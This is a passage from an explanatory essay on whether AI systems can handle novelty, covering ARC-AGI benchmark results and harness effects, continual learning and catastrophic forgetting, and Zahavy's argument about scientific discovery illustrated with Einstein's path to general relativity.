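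They also concede that very broad training data, combined with networks that generalise surprisingly well, captures a large range of useful behaviour, and that many everyday situations may not require anything more. A model could also, they say, learn something about handling the unforeseen from its training text, which contains human reasoning and discussions of uncertainty, including Knight's. They doubt that this is enough, because people can reason carefully and still overlook what they don't know, and reasoning learned from examples may break down in unfamiliar cases. But they accept that the failures of current models are "a moving target". One of their examples, in January 2025, was the ARC-AGI puzzles, which language models had failed at until shortly before then.

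### Chollet's definition and a sample puzzle

Chollet created these puzzles in 2019 to go with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He argues that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the latest version of the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

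Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the facts that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than most real ones, in which 0 is background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

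$$\begin{bmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&6\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\3&0&6\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&6&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&0\\0&3&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The left-hand pair would fit the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". The right-hand pair rules this out, because the magenta cell stops on top of the green one. Both pairs fit the rule that coloured cells fall until something stops them, which gives this answer for a new grid:

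$$\begin{bmatrix}6&0&3\\3&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\6&0&0\\3&0&3\end{bmatrix}$$

Most people can find the rule from two examples because they already know that things fall and pile up. Someone who had memorised a thousand other puzzles would still have to work out the rule for this one.

### How the grid puzzles fell

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Reasoning models scored higher. ARC Prize measured 18% for OpenAI's o1-preview. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, though OpenAI had trained it on the public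 practice puzzles. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to reasoning at the time of use, since base models without it still did poorly in 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules take several steps to work out, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original set. The annual competition limits computing power and runs without internet access, which excludes the large commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner, and that four teams passed the 85% target, which nobody had reached before.

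*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Copies of an open language model each write and test programs that might transform the grids. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. This is a small version of diversify and filter. It works because each puzzle comes with examples that expose a wrong program, which the forager with the unknown mushroom doesn't have.

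The foundation suspects that developers had in effect trained for these puzzles by then, whether or not they meant to. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours. Very narrow systems can also solve some of the original puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on only the puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the original set and 7% of ARC-AGI-2 without having learned any language.

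### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To discourage training for the test, the designers published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

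The score depends on the number of actions, so that a system can't do well by trying everything. If people need $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the model needs $a_l$, the model's score for that level is

$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero, and level $l$ has weight $l$ in the average. Suppose that a game has five levels and people need ten actions for each. A model that takes 10, 10 and 20 actions on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores

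$$\frac{1\times1+2\times1+3\times0.25}{1+2+3+4+5}=25\%$$

The human figure comes from members of the public who had never seen the games before. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the baseline rules make a low average likely.

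At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff found that the harness explained much of the low score. After every action, the harness deleted the reasoning that had led to it, so on the next turn the model had its past moves and some brief notes but none of its plans. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 grids.

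OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on those games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the model that OpenAI released in September, and Faisal gives standard-harness scores for later models. The remaining figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. However, its figure for Gemini matches the one Faisal reports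 for the adapter.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months. The harness mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness.

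In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness that is built for the test or contains knowledge of it, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize had good reason to be strict about this. In early trials, a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The adapter contains no such hints. Its score also seems more relevant to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since nobody would test people by wiping their memory of their own plans after each move. The standard harness measures more narrowly whether a model writes down what it will need later, though ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed with it.

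Astra was also more efficient than people by the test's measure. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win. Its staff now describe an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model plays a game about as efficiently as a person once it works out how the game functions.

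The measure counts actions but not the thinking between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. If that covers one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set, it comes to about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. Astra therefore used experience efficiently, which Chollet's definition emphasises, but it was expensive to run.

### Has novelty stopped being a problem?

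On one reading, these results show that the leading models can now handle novelty. The games were private and differed from the published ones, and the models had to discover the goal as well as the rules. Astra's notes suggest that it worked these out rather than finding the solution by chance. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. In another harness, which included a programming environment, it wrote a maze solver for a game with patrolling guards, then a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to what LeCun wants from a world model, although Astra wrote it in symbols. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" for those who, like him, had argued for symbolic world models. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, which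 nobody knows.

On another reading, ARC-AGI-3 became a kind of task that developers foresee. The games are all different, but one studio made them to the same design rules, with the same grid, the same few controls and levels that get harder in the same way. After March, any developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The foundation had warned about this, and had good reason to think it had happened with the grid puzzles. Outsiders don't know what Astra trained on.

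ARC Prize's scores for smaller models fit the second explanation, at least for the older tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

If high scores on the original puzzles reflected a general ability to learn new rules, we would expect these models to score more than a few per cent on the games. They may have learned little beyond how grid puzzles work. But the games are also much longer, and small models may fail because they lose track of what they have found out. Frieder's system gives some support to this second explanation. It used a compressed open model that kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files, and it scored 75.56% on the games' public leaderboard. None of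 its weights were trained on the test games, though for part of the run it used weights from additional reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent at work.

These explanations are compatible. Even if Astra did practise on thousands of invented games, it would still have had to work out the rules of each private game. People also get better at new video games by playing others, and most of the human testers had presumably played games before. Practice of this kind is meta-learning, and the objection of Lehman and colleagues still applies to it. The model becomes good at new instances of a kind that someone chose, which is useful, but the ability may not carry over to situations of a new kind. The ARC results refute the claim that language models can't learn anything that is missing from their training data, but they don't show whether a model would do well in a situation that resembles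 none of its practice. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not call Astra an AGI.

### Failures that are hard to predict

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a high score on one kind of task is weaker evidence for a model than for a person. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but the abilities of AI systems are "jagged", with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on others that look much the same. She gives the example of researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to school-level word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers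 tested did substantially worse on problems of this type than on the originals.

Those models are out of date, and the best current ones may find such problems easy. Mitchell's reasons for distrusting benchmarks have held up better. A model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model can also be right for the wrong reasons, like a network that learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by the rulers that doctors had placed beside them. And an accuracy score doesn't measure how well the answers hold up when the questions are reworded. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the first problem better than most tests because its games are private, but the other two can still affect it.

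The foundation disagrees with Mitchell about the unevenness itself. It argued in the spring that "jagged" is imprecise, because models do well wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and answers could be checked exactly during training, and do worse elsewhere. If so, one could predict many of the failures by looking for tasks without a reliable checker. Marcus expects the same of Astra. Mitchell's account implies that surprises will also turn up in fields where models usually do well, such as school arithmetic. The difference matters in practice because a company can keep people in charge of tasks nobody can check, but can't easily guard against errors in tasks it believes the model has mastered.

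A test could distinguish adaptability from practice at a foreseen kind of task by using tasks that are progressively less like the ARC games. People who had never worked on ARC would design the tasks after the model's training had ended, and each model or person would get one attempt. Some tasks would be ordinary ARC games with new rules. Others would drop the grid, involve chance, or change the rules halfway through without notice. The tasks least like ARC would have no levels and no clear point at which the player has won. People would find the later tasks harder too, so the test should compare how fast the scores fall. If a model's score falls about as fast as the human score, the model can handle novelty in roughly the way people do, but if its score drops sharply as soon as the format changes, it had mostly learned the format.

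A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a model, one with invented games and one without, and testing both on the private games. If the copy trained without invented games did nearly as well, practice could not explain the result. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, may give a partial answer sooner. Faisal reports that it should appear in the first quarter of 2027. First-day scores, from models that companies finished before they saw the format, will be more informative than scores from a few months later. The harness should keep the model's reasoning, or scores could be low for the same reason they were at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Even then, a low score would be hard to interpret, because the designers want the new tasks to require inventing ideas as well as adapting to unfamiliar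 rules, and a model could fail at either.

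## Learning after training has ended

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training is over. People usually remember a game they have learned, and many get better at their jobs for years. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each ARC game while playing it, but its weights did not change, so a fresh copy without its notes would have to start again. GPT-5 also lacks continual learning, which is why it scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Some researchers expect that no language model will become generally intelligent without it.

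### Why developers freeze the weights

A developer could keep training a model on each day's conversations. But every weight contributes to many skills, so a change that helps the model learn something new can make it worse at something it could already do.

A toy model predicts whether an animal can fly (1 for yes, 0 for no) by adding up the weights that apply to the animal. It has one weight for feathers and one for being light, and both start at zero. Training on robins, which are feathered and light, raises each weight to 0.5, so they add up to 1. The model then trains only on ostriches, which have feathers but are heavy.

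| Training so far | Feathers weight | Lightness weight | Robin (should be 1) | Ostrich (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robins, then only ostriches | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robins and ostriches mixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a model on new data can damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a small model scores whether a bird can fly by adding up the weights of the bird's features. After training on robins, it gives a weight of 0.5 to feathers and 0.5 to a second feature that ostriches lack. If it then trains only on ostriches, which have feathers but can't fly, the feathers weight falls to 0. The robin's score drops from 1 to 0.5, although no training example showed a robin that couldn't fly. Weights of 0 for feathers and 1 for the second feature would fit both birds, and the same algorithm finds them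 if the training data mixes robins and ostriches.

Pre-training largely avoids catastrophic forgetting by mixing all subjects together. A developer who wants to add a skill later can mix old examples with the new ones, but has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Even if models could learn new things without forgetting old ones, developers would still have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each token, and it can use one reading for thousands of conversations at once. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use its hardware fully. A single user with a private set of weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. Developers also test a fixed model before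 they release it. If the weights changed every day, the tests would soon be out of date, and a malicious user could try to teach the model something harmful.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection than that models' weights are frozen. He and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that AI has nearly used up what it can learn from human data, and that agents should now learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They want agents to have one continuous "stream" of experience lasting years, whereas current systems mostly handle short episodes and carry little from one to the next. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and heart rate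 for months and adjust its advice to what had worked.

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, recorded in September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. To learn during ordinary use, a system also needs a way to tell whether it did the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and a prediction about the world is right if it comes true. Sutton thinks a language model in conversation has neither standard. It replies, the user responds, and the model does not change even if the response was unexpected. He concluded that pre-training can't even serve as a starting point for learning, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth and nothing in the model's set-up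 defines what is true.

Patel objected that a model, if asked, will predict what the user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that it would not adjust when the prediction failed. Patel then pointed out that models drop a bad approach halfway through a maths problem, and that those that won olympiad gold seem to have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that they were in some way given that goal. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because one can compute the consequences of an assumption but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world.

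His description fits a base model fairly well. It fits a model after reinforcement learning less well, because tests show whether a program is right, and running the program is a small experiment on the world. The claim that models don't respond to surprise is also too strong, since Astra checked its predictions about an ARC game against what happened. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that a system may learn "by any means", including from its context with no change to its weights. The remaining, narrower objection is that what a model learns from its context doesn't last.

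Sutton has a good argument for learning after training, which he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind, so no training set can cover the particular colleagues, customers and machines that a system will meet. The system has to learn about them once it is in use. More pre-training doesn't solve this, since the missing facts may not exist until after the model's release.

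Sutton's claim that language models are the wrong place to start is weaker. He told Patel that children learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nobody can show an infant which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so young hunters must first copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered copying a small addition to trial and error. Copying followed by practice is roughly how developers now train language models, and Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful. He still rejects that approach because, in his experience, researchers who take it become attached to it and lose to methods that rely on learning and computing power. Silver is now testing the alternative. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement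 by his investors, Huang and Lin write that his new company is building a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training.

### A worker who never improves

Patel is more optimistic about language models than Sutton, but he also thinks their inability to learn on the job is an important limitation. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending perhaps a hundred hours on tools to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models about "5/10" at these jobs, and they did not improve. His human editors had improved a great deal by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. He concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence. If progress stopped that day, he expected AI to replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

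His best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the instructions become.

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that learning on the job matters but doubted that it was usually the main obstacle. At the time, people given three hours for a programming task did better than models, and Greenblatt blamed the models' poor judgement and confusion. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. METR's later results support him on programming,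 where agents progressed from tasks of a few hours to tasks of about a week without any new way of learning while in use.

The newsletter Interconnects argued that larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, countered such optimism by pointing out that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build environments where models practise using web browsers and Excel, which would make little sense if systems that could learn such skills on the job were close. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company might want to sell an Excel agent this year whatever it expects next year.

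Anthropic's staff have been the most confident about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast still treated continual learning as a future development. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives even odds that an AI will be able to learn any office job as well as a person does by 2032.

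### Six ways to carry experience forward

Developers already have several partial substitutes for human learning, which differ in what they keep.

| Method | What persists | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Nothing after the session | The tokens of the examples | Skills that need long practice |
| Longer context | The full record, while it fits | More computation for every new token | Finding details in a long text |
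| Written notes | Whatever someone wrote down | Writing and rereading them | Skills and reasons that nobody put into words |
| Retrieval | Every stored record | Storage and searching | The model doesn't search, or finds the wrong record |
| Periodic retraining | New weights shared by all users | A training run, usually with old data mixed in | One user's needs, and anything since the last run |
| Weight updates during use | New weights, perhaps for one user | Training, and a separate copy to run | Forgetting, and testing a model that keeps changing |

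In-context learning can work surprisingly well within one session. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions became good because his rewrites were in its context. None of this improvement carried over to the next session.

A longer context postpones this loss, but a model can't always use the information in its context. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) hid a long random identifier in a text and asked several models to find it. A transformer found it 78% of the time in 4,000 tokens of text and 41% of the time in 16,000. These were research models, and commercial models can take in far more text, so the figures don't apply to them.

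Most agents now remember things through notes. *How we teach AI models* describes the usual practice, in which users write rules and "skills" for the agent to read later. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together pass for learning on the job, even if nobody finds a way to update the weights. In one failure of this approach, Patel's coding agent undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

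The saxophone comparison makes notes seem less useful than they are. A beginner has none of the skills the instructions call for, while a language model starts with most of what an office job needs and may lack only facts, such as which client hates phone calls. Notes work well for such facts, and Astra could use them to carry what it had found from one level of a game to the next. They will help less with an editor's sense of timing, which the editor may not be able to explain.

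Retrieval stores more than notes do, but it doesn't change the model any more than they do. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with two stores of past prompts and responses, one for recent exchanges and one for frequent or important ones. In a test with 310 prompts, the agents found a match 47.7% of the time. This saves computation on repeated questions, but a match shows only that someone had asked something similar before.

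Periodic retraining changes a model's weights. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a former student of Sutton's, gives the example of Cursor, a company whose programming tool suggests the next piece of code. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates its model on all of it at once. The size and variety of the batch protect the model's old skills, but a user who wants to teach it something specific has to compete with everyone else in the batch. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, commenting on Patel's essay, expected companies to retrain every week and eventually every day, until a more elegant method replaced retraining.

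### Experiments with weights that change

Behrouz and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A transformer's attention responds to every new token, while its feedforward blocks, the small networks that hold much of its knowledge, never change after training. They describe these as two extreme frequencies of updating, infinity and zero, and fill in the range between them. Their design, Hope, passes each token's representation $o_t$ through a chain of blocks (MLPs):

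$$y_t=\mathrm{MLP}^{(f_k)}\big(\cdots \mathrm{MLP}^{(f_1)}(o_t)\big)$$

Each $f$ is the frequency at which that block updates its weights. Fast blocks learn new information quickly but soon lose it, while slow blocks keep it longer. A slower block may still hold what a fast block has lost, so the model can partly recover it.

To test this, Behrouz and colleagues converted two of Meta's Llama 3 models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort short texts into categories that arrived in groups, without losing the earlier ones. The three sets of texts covered 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question to a bank, and 70 kinds of Wikipedia article. Hope was the most accurate on all three. It beat the same Llama models given the same extra training but with ordinary blocks, which had to rely on in-context learning. It also beat elastic weight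 consolidation, an older method that resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and a system with a separate learner outside the model.

This is a fair comparison and an encouraging one, but sorting questions for a bank is a long way from learning to work in one. The search for hidden items also exposed a weakness. Behrouz and colleagues built one version of Hope without ordinary attention and one with it, and compared both with a transformer. With 16,000 tokens of text, the success rates were:

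| Item to find | Transformer | Hope | Hope with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass-key | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A long random identifier | 40.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| The right line among several | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |
| Several values for one key | 21.5% | 11.4% | 24.8% |

Without attention, Hope has to compress everything it reads into a fixed number of weights, which again loses some exact details. With attention, it does about as well as the transformer on most of these tasks. Updating the weights therefore looks more like an addition to context than a replacement for it.

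*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measures how quickly a model can run out of room for updates. Developers often store each weight as one of a few codes, each covering a small range of values. In-cell learning moves a weight only within its range, so the stored file never changes. The method updated a model for four tasks in a row, and a check of 1.4 billion weights after each task found no violation of this limit. But every update uses up a constant fraction of the room that remains. If each one has $\beta$ times the effect of the one before, and the first has effect $a_1$, then the total over the model's lifetime is

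$$a_1+a_1\beta+a_1\beta^2+\dots=\frac{a_1}{1-\beta}$$

In the experiment, this capacity was about 2.9 times what a first task uses, and twelve updates would use up 90% of it. At one update per working day, the model would be nearly full within three weeks. Consolidating old updates could extend the limit, which applies to this method and not to neural networks in general. The method also did not eliminate ordinary forgetting of earlier tasks.

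Continual learning already works in narrower systems. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used five years of Bosch data to predict when machines would need maintenance. The factory introduced 25 product configurations over time, and the model had to learn each new one while the old ones stayed in production. The machines produced so much sensor data that keeping it all and retraining on it was often infeasible. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, all 25 configurations involved the same kind of prediction, and a general assistant would have to learn things that differ much more from one another.

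Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to prove it. They would give every weight its own learning speed and have the system learn those speeds too, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Separate speeds could not have saved the toy model, because it needed a higher lightness weight and the ostrich examples gave no signal to raise it. A large network has more room to put new knowledge elsewhere. Javed doesn't think developers can add the method to an existing language model, since a network has to learn how to learn from the start of its training. If he is right, the cure would require a new foundation model, though that could still be a language model. Sutton and Javed hope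 to have the method working within a couple of years. The founders of another company, Engram, already describe their models as "always training" in Sequoia's *Memory and Continual Learning*, but they gave no results.

### How much practice a skill takes

Even a model that could safely update its weights would have to learn from very little feedback, because a new employee may get only a few corrections a day. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning much from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree.

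AI systems can need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more. A person writing one proof a minute without sleeping would need 190 years to do that. The inefficiency did little harm because a computer checked the proofs, but a client could not give feedback on that many drafts.

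Many comparisons between people and models are unfair. A language model reads far more words than a child hears, but it also learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, and it lacks the child's nonverbal experience. A fair comparison would measure how much new experience each needs to learn the same skill, starting from a similar background.

Another common reply is that evolution did part of the child's learning, so pre-training should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of natural selection as well as with childhood. This is partly right. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so its brain plainly doesn't start blank. But the human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 MB, and only part of that concerns the brain. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning and some instincts, but not a large body of knowledge. It also couldn't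 have prepared people specifically for reading, which is only about 5,000 years old, or for the saxophone. People may learn these quickly because they reuse older abilities such as hearing and fine control of the hands. In that case evolution helped indirectly, and the puzzle is how people transfer those abilities so well.

Comparing an adult with a model that has finished its training avoids much of this difficulty, since both start with the background they already have. On the ARC games, Astra needed about half as many actions as people did. So a language model can learn efficiently from its context, at least in games of that kind, while learning through its weights remains inefficient. This somewhat supports Greenblatt's suspicion that better continual learning will develop from in-context learning. For example, a developer could try to train into the weights what the model has worked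 out in its context.

Greenblatt also expects companies to compensate for models' inefficient learning before they fix it. He estimated that a human brain performs roughly $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime and expected training runs to use $10^{27}$, over 3,000 times as many. Developers can use the extra computation to give models more practice. They can also pool experience by giving every copy of a model what any one copy learns. If a model needed 1,000 times as many corrections as a person but 10,000 copies were at work, the copies together would still learn ten times as fast as the person. Pooling works for skills that many users need, such as filling in a tax form. It helps much less with Patel's transcripts, since only Patel can tell the model what he likes.

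## Discovering ideas that are not in the data

Patel can tell a model that it picked a bad clip, but a scientist looking for a new theory may get no such correction, because the old theory may fit nearly every measurement. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues that current language models can't make this kind of discovery, and that none of them could have invented general relativity even with everything Einstein knew. Ten months after his paper, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many people had expected to require new mathematics.

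### Three kinds of inference

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce classified inferences by how they connect a rule, a case and a result. For example, the rule could be "rain wets the street", the case "it rained last night" and the result "the street is wet this morning".

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet |
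| Induction | Many cases and results | Rule | The street was wet after each of 50 rainy nights, so rain wets the street |
| Abduction | Rule and surprising result | Case | The street is wet and rain wets streets, so it probably rained |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The abduction in the last row would be wrong if a water main had burst.

Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, which is much harder than choosing from known causes, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose from known causes. He says they can't do what he calls manipulative abduction, in which someone plays through a situation, physically or in imagination, and arrives at a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

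### How Einstein got to general relativity

Zahavy is arguing against a theory of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sees discovery as a form of compression. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest description of the observations, which means making

$$L(T)+L(D\mid T)$$

as small as possible. $L(T)$ is the number of bits needed to state the theory, and $L(D\mid T)$ is the number needed to record whatever the theory fails to predict about the data. Pre-training works on the second term in much the same way. A system that learns by reducing its errors needs some errors to reduce, and Zahavy's main point is that Newton's theory of gravity gave it almost none.

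In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass $m_i$ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass $m_g$ measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

$$a=\frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g$$

and everything falls at the same rate if the two masses are always equal. Newton confirmed that they are to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million and Eötvös to one in a billion. The only known discrepancy in the theory was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. It was also cheap in terms of compression. Vulcan adds a mass and an orbit to $L(T)$, while curved spacetime requires a whole new theory.

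Einstein started in 1907 by imagining a man falling off a roof and realizing that the man would not feel any gravity. In another version, a physicist stands in a closed elevator in deep space that accelerates upwards at $g$. If he lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor meets both at once, so to him they seem to fall together, as they would on Earth without air. Einstein concluded that acceleration and a uniform gravitational field are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass is a coincidence in Newton's theory, but this principle leads one to expect it. One can also deduce from the principle that gravity bends light, because a beam crossing the accelerating elevator reaches the far wall slightly lower down.

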